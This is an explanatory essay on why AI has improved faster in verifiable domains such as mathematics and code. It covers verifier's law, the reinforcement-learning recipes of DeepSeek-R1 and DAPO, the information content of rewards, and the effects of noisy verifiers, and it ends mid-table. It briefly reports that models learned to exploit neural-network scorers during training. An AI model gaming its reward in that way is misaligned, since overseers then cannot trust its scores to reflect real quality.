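# Feedback quality and data availability as drivers of AI progress in verifiable domains

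## What does the claim say, and what is it compared with?

AI systems have improved faster in mathematics and programming than in most other kinds of intellectual work. By late 2026 they had proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for decades, but they still did worse than experts at some work that calls for judgment. To test such work for METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers and to score philosophical arguments (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful and that the models scored the arguments less well than people did.

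According to one explanation, how quickly AI improves in a field depends mainly on the quality of the feedback and the supply of suitable data, and less on creativity, raw insight, new algorithms or computing power. Some kinds of work are easier to check than others. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests in seconds, but somebody has to carry out a research plan to find out whether it works, and even then people may disagree about whether it was a good plan.

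A language model is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and training adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. The resulting model can imitate much of what people have written, good and bad. In a later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. The verifier can be a proof checker, a test suite, an answer key, a laboratory measurement, a person or another model. A verifiable domain is a field where checking is quick, cheap and seldom wrong.

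Both stages use computing power ("compute"), which researchers measure by counting the arithmetic operations in a training run. They compare the finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

### Verifier's law and the conditions for practice

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gave the claim its best-known form in July 2025. Wei first observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much effort as adding them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

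Verifier's law then has two parts. The ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable: many checks can run at the same time.
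4. Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the score can rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Wei's reason is that models learn faster when all five properties hold, because training can make many small adjustments, each based on a lot of information. Most benchmarks lack the fifth property because each answer is simply right or wrong, but averaging over many examples gives a graded score. For example, a model that passes 41 tasks in 100 scores higher than one that passes 37.

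A question can have an objectively true answer but no fast, scalable way to check it. O'Reilly, the technical publisher, ran an essay about the software developer Tim Bray, who read an AI-written biography of himself and found subtle errors that only he would have caught. Bray is the only reliable verifier of the facts of his life, and checking with him is slow and doesn't scale.

Verifiability also depends partly on the tools people create for checking. Checking code by reading it is slow, but once someone has written a thorough set of tests, running them takes seconds. Answer keys help in the same way. So a field's place on Wei's scale can change even if the field itself doesn't.

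This is a loose law, because nobody has a unit of verifiability and "proportional" can only mean that more of one goes with more of the other. The word "solvable" also makes the second part hard to disprove, since a defender can always call a stubborn problem unsolvable or say that its time has not come. Wei makes it somewhat easier to test by adding that any solvable problem with all five properties should be solved within "the next few years". As evidence, Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of them are easy to verify. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers rarely build or adopt benchmarks without those properties, a list of solved benchmarks cannot show how AI would have done on them.

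In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion from the history of software. Ordinary programs automate tasks that a programmer can specify step by step, but Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that neural networks automate tasks that somebody can verify, because training amounts to practice. Practice needs an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can start from scratch; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process scores each attempt. Without these features, a model has to improve through imitation or through skills that happen to carry over from other tasks.

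Resettability is the substantive addition to Wei's list. Wei's properties describe how well a result can be checked, but a result can be easy to check even when the task can be tried only once. For example, the outcome of an election is objective and public, but a campaign manager cannot run the same election ten thousand times.

Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the time people spend watching videos. Watch time is easy to measure, and a system can become extremely good at raising it whether or not viewers are better off, so a precise score can still be poor feedback. Feedback quality covers how closely the score tracks what people want, how quickly it arrives, and how finely it separates good results from slightly better ones.

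### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides "more data" into quantity, quality and coverage, a breakdown it credits to Herbie Bradley. Quantity means more of what a developer already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or coding exercises of the same difficulty. Quality means data that teaches the same skills at a higher standard, such as step-by-step expert solutions to hard mathematics problems. Coverage means data on skills absent from the existing collection.

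Coverage is the easiest to overlook. Forethought gives the example of a collection with many finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them. Adding a million more finished spreadsheets would not supply that record. Research has a similar problem, since there is a lot of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates good taste in choosing what to investigate.

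Data and feedback overlap in practice. Forethought classifies harder practice environments for reinforcement learning as data quality, but each environment is a set of tasks with a verifier, so it also provides feedback. Whether data or feedback contributed more to progress in a given field may therefore depend on how one classifies these environments.

### Feedback for the model and feedback for the researcher

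Feedback improves models through two loops. In the training loop, the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and the score is used to update the model's weights. In the evaluation loop, researchers try a new training method or mix of data, run a benchmark, and keep the change if the result improves. The training loop requires millions of scores, so scoring has to be automated, while the evaluation loop can use slower and more expensive judges as long as there are enough of them.

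If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a pass rate near one half, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points with 500 automatically marked tasks and about 11 points with 20 tasks that experts mark by hand. With only those 20 tasks, a new method's true gain of five points will usually be indistinguishable from noise.

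In fields where answers are hard to check, AI systems therefore get less useful feedback, and their progress is harder to measure. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes evaluations for hard-to-verify tasks as notoriously difficult to create, and says that large-scale versions require compromises such as imperfect AI judges. Its author suspects that most people rely instead on their daily experience with the models. The newsletter Understanding AI says that most existing tests use self-contained tasks with clear answers, unlike much of what people do at work.

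Feedback quality is hard to separate from rival explanations such as better algorithms, because it also affects which algorithms researchers keep. A researcher with a new algorithm will probably keep it if it raises scores on mathematics and code, since those are the scores available, and may never learn how it affected strategic advice. Algorithmic progress then favours checkable fields even when the idea itself has nothing to do with checking. Some of the apparent lag in judgment may also be progress that nobody has managed to record. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's Matt Putz said tasks that rely heavily on judgment are much harder to study and especially to quantify.

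### The rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is computing power. If it were the main driver everywhere, models with more training compute would beat models with less in nearly every field, progress would speed up and slow down with spending on chips, and whether a machine can mark the answers would matter little. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that higher training compute explains 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier. This is good evidence about why one leading model beats another, but it has little bearing on why a single model is better at algebra than at judging research proposals.

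"Algorithms" here means training methods and network design. If they were the main driver, a new method should help even with old data and fixed compute, and it should usually help many fields at once. The standard measure is the compute efficiency gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. This measure does not isolate algorithms, because Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and better training techniques in the same figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that data quality may account for most of it.

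A deeper argument for algorithms concerns sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to pick up a skill. Animals seem far more sample-efficient than current models, as *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) observes. If so, data is scarce only relative to what today's methods need. Forethought relies heavily on this argument, claiming that a sufficiently good learning algorithm would need about as many examples of a job as a human trainee does, and that the examples could be just as messy. The claim about feedback and data is better supported as a description of current training than as a permanent fact about learning.

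Creativity, or insight, is the hardest rival explanation to define. Its strong version predicts that problems needing a truly new idea will stay unsolved however good the checker is, which the theorems of 2026 make difficult to maintain. A milder version says the scarce skill is choosing the question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) fits that version, since it reports that people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But choosing a research direction also has slow, noisy feedback, so the feedback explanation also predicts that models will be weak at it.

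The informative cases are those where the two explanations lead to different predictions. One kind is a problem that needs originality but whose solution is easy to check, such as an open conjecture. Another is a task that needs no originality but was absent from training. Karpathy gave an example in April 2026, in a talk he posted as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*. When someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to drive or walk, leading models may recommend walking. Karpathy contrasted this with the same models' ability to rework a 100,000-line codebase. This is an anecdote, but a lack of creativity is an unlikely explanation for the mistake.

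In the talk, Karpathy also raised a rival explanation that the usual list leaves out, the attention of AI companies. Karpathy now attributes the uneven abilities of models to tasks being "verifiable" plus "labs care". For example, models improved sharply at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Karpathy credits to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI added to pretraining. Programming is checkable, rich in data and very profitable, so its rapid progress alone cannot show which of these factors caused it.

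### Three meanings of "matters more"

The claim that feedback and data matter more than compute might be meant to answer any of three questions: why one model is good at programming but poor at planning research, why a model from 2026 is better than one from 2023, or where to spend the next million dollars. These questions can have different answers, as a toy model shows.

Let the score in field *i* be

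*S*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ × log₁₀ *C*

where *C* is total training compute as a multiple of some starting level, and *b*ᵢ is the number of points the field gains from each tenfold increase. Good feedback and plentiful data make *b*ᵢ large. Say it is 10 for programming and 2 for research planning. If compute grows a thousandfold, programming gains 30 points and research planning gains 6.

The 24-point gap between the fields comes entirely from *b*. Both fields had the same *C*, so if they also had the same *b*, the gap would be zero at any level of compute. A factor that every field shares cannot alone explain why fields differ. But all of the change over time comes from *C*, because neither field would change if compute stayed at its starting level. An advocate of feedback and an advocate of compute could therefore both be right, since the first is explaining the gap between fields and the second is explaining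 the change over time.

The argument applies to total compute. Companies also decide how to divide compute among fields, and a model may be better at code than at law because far more of its training went to practising code. But this kind of practice needs a verifier, so the division depends partly on where good feedback exists.

*b* also changes over time, as people write better tests and collect better data, and the gain then can't be divided cleanly between *b* and compute. Take a field where *b* rises from 5 to 10 while log₁₀ *C* rises from 1 to 3. The score goes from 5 to 30, a gain of 25. Compute growth alone would have added 10 points, and the better *b* alone would have added 5. The other 10 come from the two increases combined. Reinforcement learning on language models looks like an example. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that it required both new algorithms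 and pretrained models that were already good enough to earn some reward on their first attempts. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* credits data with a 12.0-fold efficiency gain from 2019 to 2025 and model improvements with a 3.7-fold gain, but such estimates concern change over time and do not explain why fields differ.

The causes of past gains also don't determine where to spend next. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates the question of what drove earlier gains from the question of what algorithms could achieve if total compute stopped growing. In the toy model, after compute has grown a thousandfold, another tenfold increase would add 10 points in programming and only 2 in research planning. Doubling *b* for research planning, from 2 to 4, would add 6 points without more compute. The better investment depends on what each costs, and a reliable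 verifier for research plans may be very expensive or impossible to build.

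## How does a checkable answer turn into a better model?

A verifier only returns a score, so training has to turn many scores into small changes to the billions of numbers inside a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one way to do this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek has since released stronger models, including the one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), but R1 is still a good public example because most leading companies publish little about their training.

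### One training step

DeepSeek took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and turned it into a model named R1-Zero through reinforcement learning alone. Each training step went like this:

1. The system drew 32 questions, each with a reference answer or a set of tests.
2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, 512 in total. The attempts differed because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random.
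3. A program scored every attempt. In mathematics, an attempt earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 if it didn't. A separate reward covered the required layout.
4. For each question, the system subtracted the mean score of the 16 attempts from each attempt's own score. The difference is the attempt's "advantage".
5. The system adjusted the model's weights, making attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

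The adjusted model then wrote new attempts at new questions.

Suppose a group has 8 attempts and 2 of them are correct. The mean score is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. In symbols, the step moves the weights in the direction

*g* = (1/*G*) × Σᵢ *A*ᵢ × ∇ log *π*(*o*ᵢ | *q*), where *A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

- *q* is the question, *G* is the number of attempts at it, and *o*ᵢ is attempt number *i*.
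- *π*(*o*ᵢ | *q*) is the probability that the model, with its current weights, answers *q* with exactly the text *o*ᵢ.
- ∇ log *π*(*o*ᵢ | *q*) is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, meaning the direction in which to change the weights to raise it fastest.
- *r*ᵢ is the attempt's score, *r̄* is the group's mean score, and *A*ᵢ is the advantage.
- Σᵢ adds up the results for all the attempts in the group.

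The model's expected score on a question *q* is the sum of *π*(*o* | *q*) × *r*(*o*) over every possible answer *o*, where *π*(*o* | *q*) is the probability that the model writes *o* and *r*(*o*) is the score *o* receives. Changing the model's weights changes *π* but not *r*, and ∇*π* = *π* × ∇ log *π*. The gradient of the expected score is therefore the average of *r* × ∇ log *π* over answers that the model itself writes, so a sample of its attempts is enough to estimate it. This is called a policy gradient because "policy" is the technical word for the model's way of choosing what to write.

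The calculation never uses a derivative of *r*, so it works with any verifier that returns a number. The verifier doesn't have to output an explanation of what was wrong or a better answer.

Subtracting the mean makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the estimate's average direction, and it shrinks the average size only by a constant factor, which a slightly higher learning rate cancels. Without the subtraction, wrong answers with a score of 0 would have no effect, and training would keep reinforcing answers to questions the model already gets right every time.

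The method is crude in that it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. Useful steps stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the successful ones.

This core goes back to Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), adds three things to it. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, limits how far one update can shift the probability of an answer ("clipping"), and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

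Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek did not show the model any worked solutions in this stage. The model's answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried alternatives.

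The training questions had to have answers that the verifier could check. DeepSeek included 26,000 mathematics questions with definite answers in its reasoning dataset, but left out proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. It also avoided using neural networks to score reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

### What later recipes changed

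Other groups struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, started from the open model Qwen2.5-32B. Plain GRPO reached 30 points on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same starting model. The team then added changes one after another:

| Change | What it does | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | Starting point | 30 |
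| Overlong filtering | Ignores attempts that hit the length limit, instead of marking them as failures | 36 |
| Higher upper clip | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Soft length penalty | Lowers the score gradually as an answer nears the limit | 41 |
| Token-level averaging | Gives every token equal weight, so long answers count for more | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | Drops questions where all attempts were right or all were wrong, and draws replacements | 50 |

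Most of the gain came from changes to the feedback or the choice of tasks, so it is not clear evidence for algorithms, even though the score rose by two thirds with the same starting model. Overlong filtering, the length penalty and dynamic sampling are all changes of this kind, and together they account for 17 of the 20 points. That split is rough, because each gain may depend on the changes made before it.

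The team also dropped GRPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. It rewrote its 17,000 questions to make the answers easier to mark. If an answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, for example, the new question asked for *a* + *b* + *c*. A simple program can compare two integers without mistakes, but it may not recognise that two differently written expressions are equal.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removed two divisions from GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. When one attempt in eight succeeds, this division raises that attempt's advantage from 0.875 to about 2.6, but when four succeed, it raises each successful attempt's advantage only from 0.5 to 1. Dividing by answer length reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers, which encourages longer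 wrong answers. Without the two divisions, wrong answers became much shorter.

Some of these repairs did not help in other studies. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear gain from removing the divisions. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling used more compute and led to lower accuracy after about step 75. The recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) still filters out groups with identical scores, and it permanently removes any question the model answers correctly at least 90% of the time. Most versions of that recipe with one component removed reached a similar final performance.

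### Which tasks teach the model anything

If all the attempts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights, apart from any penalty for drifting from the reference model. The model therefore learns from a group only if at least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails.

Let *p* be the pass rate, the probability that one attempt is correct. If the attempts are independent, all 8 fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸ and all 8 succeed with probability *p*⁸. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

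1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group of 8 | Attempts needed per mixed group | Information in one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 8 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 57% | 14 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.01 | 8% | 104 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | about 1,000 | 0.01 bits |

Very easy tasks are just as wasteful as very hard ones, since a pass rate of 0.99 gives the same figures as 0.01. Larger groups help with hard tasks but require the model to write more attempts. At a pass rate of 0.001, a group needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of containing at least one success.

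The same pattern appears in real training runs. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used groups of 8 and counted how often each question affected the model. The easy questions affected it on an average of 5.26 steps per run, and the hardest on 2.14. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a small model on 190 problems that it had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The scores then had no influence on the update, which came only from the penalty for drifting.

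Average pass rates can hide this problem. A model that averages 50% might solve each task half the time, in which case nearly every group is useful. It might also solve half the tasks every time and the rest never, in which case no group is useful.

Some mixed groups are more informative than others. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count the pairs of one success and one failure in a group. A group of eight attempts with four successes has 16 such pairs, but a group with one success has only 7, so they tried to push lopsided groups towards a 50% pass rate. If the model had solved a task once or twice in eight attempts, they restarted it partway through a successful attempt, and if it had solved the task six or seven times, partway through a failed one.

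Helping with hard tasks and making easy tasks harder mainly sped up training. A small model practising mathematics matched the ordinary method's best training score in 110 steps instead of 211. With help on the hard tasks alone, it took 186 steps, so much of the saving came from making easy tasks harder. On software tasks, a larger model matched the ordinary method's best result in half the time, but its own best score was only slightly higher, at 29.5% against 27.4%.

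*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses parts of reference solutions to get a training signal from problems that the model never solves by itself. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) spends more attempts on hard questions instead of discarding them, because discarding them biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. That bias is a good reason not to treat a 50% pass rate as ideal. Although that rate gives the most feedback per attempt, a rare success on a hard problem may teach the model something more valuable.

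### How much information a score carries

The last column of the table uses the standard measure of information. One bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no result when both outcomes were equally likely. For a pass rate of *p*, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

If the model nearly always fails, you learn very little from seeing it fail again.

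Unlike reinforcement learning, pretraining gives feedback on every token. In the 2025 essay *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the two methods for an answer one token long. Pretraining reveals the right token, which carries −log₂ *p* bits if the model had given it probability *p*. At *p* = 0.001 that is about 10 bits, nearly 900 times as much as the pass-or-fail result. At *p* = 0.5, both give one bit. Patel adds that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate may take a similar amount of compute, so a model starting from scratch would spend most of its training at low pass rates, where reinforcement learning is weakest.

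Real answers are also much longer than one token. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that pretraining supplies about 3 bits of information per token for most of training. He puts reinforcement learning on long reasoning at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, and perhaps less than one bit per million on tasks that take a person hours. Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit could raise them.

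DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt's mark for correctness carried at most one bit of information, so the total was at most 5.3 million bits, less than one megabyte. The base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at 3 bits each is about 44 trillion bits, roughly eight million times as much. The much smaller amount of information from reinforcement learning was still enough to raise the AIME score fivefold.

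So counting bits is a poor way to predict improvement. One explanation, from *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), is that most of the information in pretraining concerns details that hardly matter for solving a given problem, such as the exact wording of a sentence, while every bit from the verifier is about whether the model succeeded. The essay also agrees with Patel that pretraining must first lift the pass rate well above zero. It says developers can help do this through "mid-training", an extra stage in which they train the model on material similar to the tasks it will later practise.

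Ord's essay and the 2026 essay both predict that reinforcement learning will produce narrow gains. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose individually, but practice with a verifier mostly improves the tasks practised. If they are right, this would help explain why the same model improves more in checkable fields than in others. Neither essay tests this hypothesis with an experiment.

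A verifier is therefore useful only with tasks of suitable difficulty, and which tasks are suitable depends on what the model already knows. DeepSeek's base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. As the model improves, developers need harder questions, because the old ones stop producing a mix of right and wrong answers. Data thus determines how much feedback a model can use. The *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), names hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute as the key, rather than large amounts of human annotation.

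### Keeping the answers that pass

A developer can also use a verifier to produce training data. The model writes many answers, the verifier discards the wrong ones, and the developer trains a model to imitate the rest, token by token, as in pretraining. Researchers call the selection step rejection sampling.

After its first rounds of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek filtered its model's answers to build a new training set. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, puts the set at about 800,000 examples, including some that don't involve reasoning tasks. Thousands of competition programming problems had no official tests, so DeepSeek built its own. A model wrote programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek threw out any test that known correct solutions failed, then kept those that caught mistakes in known wrong solutions.

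When answers are scored 0 or 1, imitating the correct ones amounts to applying the policy-gradient formula without subtracting the mean score. Only correct attempts affect the update, so the model never learns directly from its failures. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* says that in practice, repeatedly retraining a model on its own successes works less well than policy gradients, even though imitation gives feedback on every token.

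A verified solution remains correct, so it can help train a different model later, even though policy gradients work best with fresh attempts from the current model. DeepSeek used outputs from its large model to train several smaller ones. A verifier and enough computing power can therefore add to a field's supply of data. The method still needs some successes to start with, and a filter that checks only the final answer will keep solutions that reached it by faulty reasoning.

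### Guess-and-check on a single problem

Sometimes the aim is to solve one valuable problem, and it doesn't matter whether the model gets better at others. Google's AlphaEvolve, which is built for this, generates candidate solutions, scores them, and produces new candidates from the ones that did well. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes it as a clever form of guess-and-check and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. In ordinary machine learning, a system that works only on the problem it practised on has failed, but that is fine here because nobody has solved the problem before and one solution is enough.

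*Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes AlphaEvolve, which searches for a solution that passes the verifier, from RLVR, which searches for a policy whose solutions pass. The two therefore need different kinds of verifier. A competition question is easy to mark during training because somebody already has the answer. Unsolved problems have no answer key, so AlphaEvolve needs ones whose solutions can be checked directly. For example, a program can measure a proposed arrangement of hexagons without knowing the best one.

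A low pass rate also matters less here. If each independent guess has a 0.001 chance of being right, 1,000 guesses have a 63% chance of including a correct one, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. That many guesses may be worthwhile for an important open problem, but it would be a very inefficient way to train a model. A graded score improves the odds further because the search can build on a candidate that is only slightly better than the last, whereas a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish a near miss from nonsense.

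### Why delay matters

The result of one attempt can only improve later attempts. If each check takes a month, a model can go through at most 12 successive rounds in a year, however many checks run at once. Running ten thousand experiments in parallel gives more evidence about what works, but no experiment can use that evidence until the next month. At one step per month, R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps would have taken about 867 years.

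Zhu and colleagues report that an ordinary training step took 10 to 13 minutes for small models practising mathematics, which allows 40,000 to 50,000 steps a year. For larger models fixing software, a step took 27 to 39 minutes, or 13,000 to 20,000 a year. The models and hardware also differed, so the tasks explain only part of the difference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) identifies writing attempts as a major bottleneck, which even an instant verifier cannot remove.

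Parallel attempts can replace successive rounds of training only if there are far more of them. Suppose a model passes the first level of a series of tasks half the time, and each further level cuts its pass rate a thousandfold. Once it masters a level, it passes the next one half the time, so with one round per level it climbs 12 levels in 12 rounds. Getting a success one level early takes about a thousand times as many attempts, and two levels early about a million times as many. Real tasks are less regular, but the same problem arises wherever later skills build on earlier ones.

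Doing other training while waiting for results doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model that made the attempts is out of date by the time the results arrive. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* observes that reinforcement learning on language models is very sensitive to this staleness.

Slow feedback can limit training even when the feedback is otherwise good. Tests can show objectively whether a repair to a large program works, but they took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the reason R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering benchmarks.

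A developer can sometimes replace a slow check with an early estimate of the result, but this risks rewarding the wrong thing. A model could also learn more from each result. Patel points out that an entrepreneur whose company fails learns far more than the fact that it failed. The 12 rounds would limit a model less if it could do the same.

### The researchers' loop

Researchers, too, depend on fast feedback when they decide which methods to keep. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to three practices that matured together: shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun exactly, and challenges. A challenge has a public dataset, a defined task, a numerical score and a leaderboard.

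With all three in place, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing and see whether the score improves. Other researchers can then build on the result. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and argues that removing any one of the practices blocks it:

- Without a challenge, people can explore the data but have no common task or number to improve.
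- Without shared code, they can see who won but cannot build on the winning method. Donoho's example is the Netflix Challenge, a million-dollar contest.
- Without shared data, which is common in clinical research because patient records are private, they cannot repeat the experiment.

Donoho even suggests that, with similar investment, other methods could have produced many of the same advances if deep learning had never taken off, citing earlier decades when challenges in speech, fingerprint and face recognition brought steady gains with older techniques.

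That record is good evidence that challenges help, but much weaker evidence that the choice of algorithm hardly matters, because nobody can rerun the 2010s without deep learning. Donoho acknowledges that computing power also grew enormously in the same years. Challenges are also easiest to set up in fields where success is easy to score, so some of the progress may be due to the fields themselves. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists 16 published responses to the essay. Juliana Freire asked in the title of hers whether the approach can scale beyond machine learning.

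The leading AI companies now keep much of their code and data private, which should slow the field as a whole if Donoho is right. Each company can still run the same loop internally, where its staff share everything.

The work that followed R1 is a small, public example of the loop. DeepSeek published its algorithm and results, but the *DAPO* team's first attempt to reproduce those results fell 17 points short, and the team suspected that important training details were missing. It then released its own code and dataset along with its score. By May 2026, Zhu and colleagues could test one new idea against a baseline that used DAPO's filter, open models and a public software benchmark.

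## How much do errors in the feedback matter?

The calculations so far assume that the verifier is always right. Real verifiers reject some correct answers (false negatives) and accept some wrong ones (false positives). A crude checker with 1/2 in its answer key may reject 0.5, and a test suite may pass a faulty program because none of its tests trigger the bug. Experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers test fairly directly whether feedback quality is the main driver of progress, since it could hardly be if models learned just as well from bad feedback as from good.

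### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers with probability *t* and wrong answers with probability *f*, whatever the answers look like. A model with pass rate *p* then earns an average reward of

*q* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*

Every attempt's expected score includes *f*, so subtracting the group's mean score removes it and leaves the true signal multiplied by *t* − *f*. This factor is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses at random.

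A weaker signal takes more attempts to detect. Rewards of 0 or 1 have variance *q*(1 − *q*), so the number of attempts it takes to detect a given small improvement in *p* is proportional to

*q*(1 − *q*) / (*t* − *f*)²

If the pass rate is one half and the verifier errs equally often in both directions, *q* stays at 0.5 and only the denominator changes. With a verifier that is right 90% of the time, *t* − *f* is 0.8 and about 1.6 times as many attempts are needed as with a perfect one. At 60% accuracy, *t* − *f* is 0.2 and 25 times as many are needed. Much the same problem arises in training, because each update depends on telling better attempts from worse ones using equally noisy scores.

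*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a whole training run, assuming that chance variation averages out. Under that assumption, any positive *t* − *f* eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier. At zero there is no systematic progress, and below zero, where the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, training makes the model worse. The number of training steps grows as 1/(*t* − *f*), without the square in the formula above, so a value of 0.5 doubles it. To keep chance variation equally small, each step would also need twice as many attempts, which gives that formula's factor of four.

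They trained a small model to write Python and saw the predicted switch at zero. But real training runs end, so a model whose learning is delayed finishes with a lower score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With *t* − *f* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

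### Hard problems need stricter verifiers

False positives do the most damage when correct answers are rare. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, about nine in ten accepted answers are wrong. To keep that share below a tenth, the verifier can accept at most about 0.1% of wrong answers, or about 0.01% if the model solves the problem only 0.1% of the time.

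The table applies both formulas to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for three mathematics verifiers. The first two rows come from MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, and the third comes from a test with artificially corrupted answers.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Attempts needed at *p* = 0.5 | Attempts needed at *p* = 0.01 | Wrong share of accepted answers at *p* = 0.01 |
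|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 0% |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 3.8 times | 90 times | 98% |
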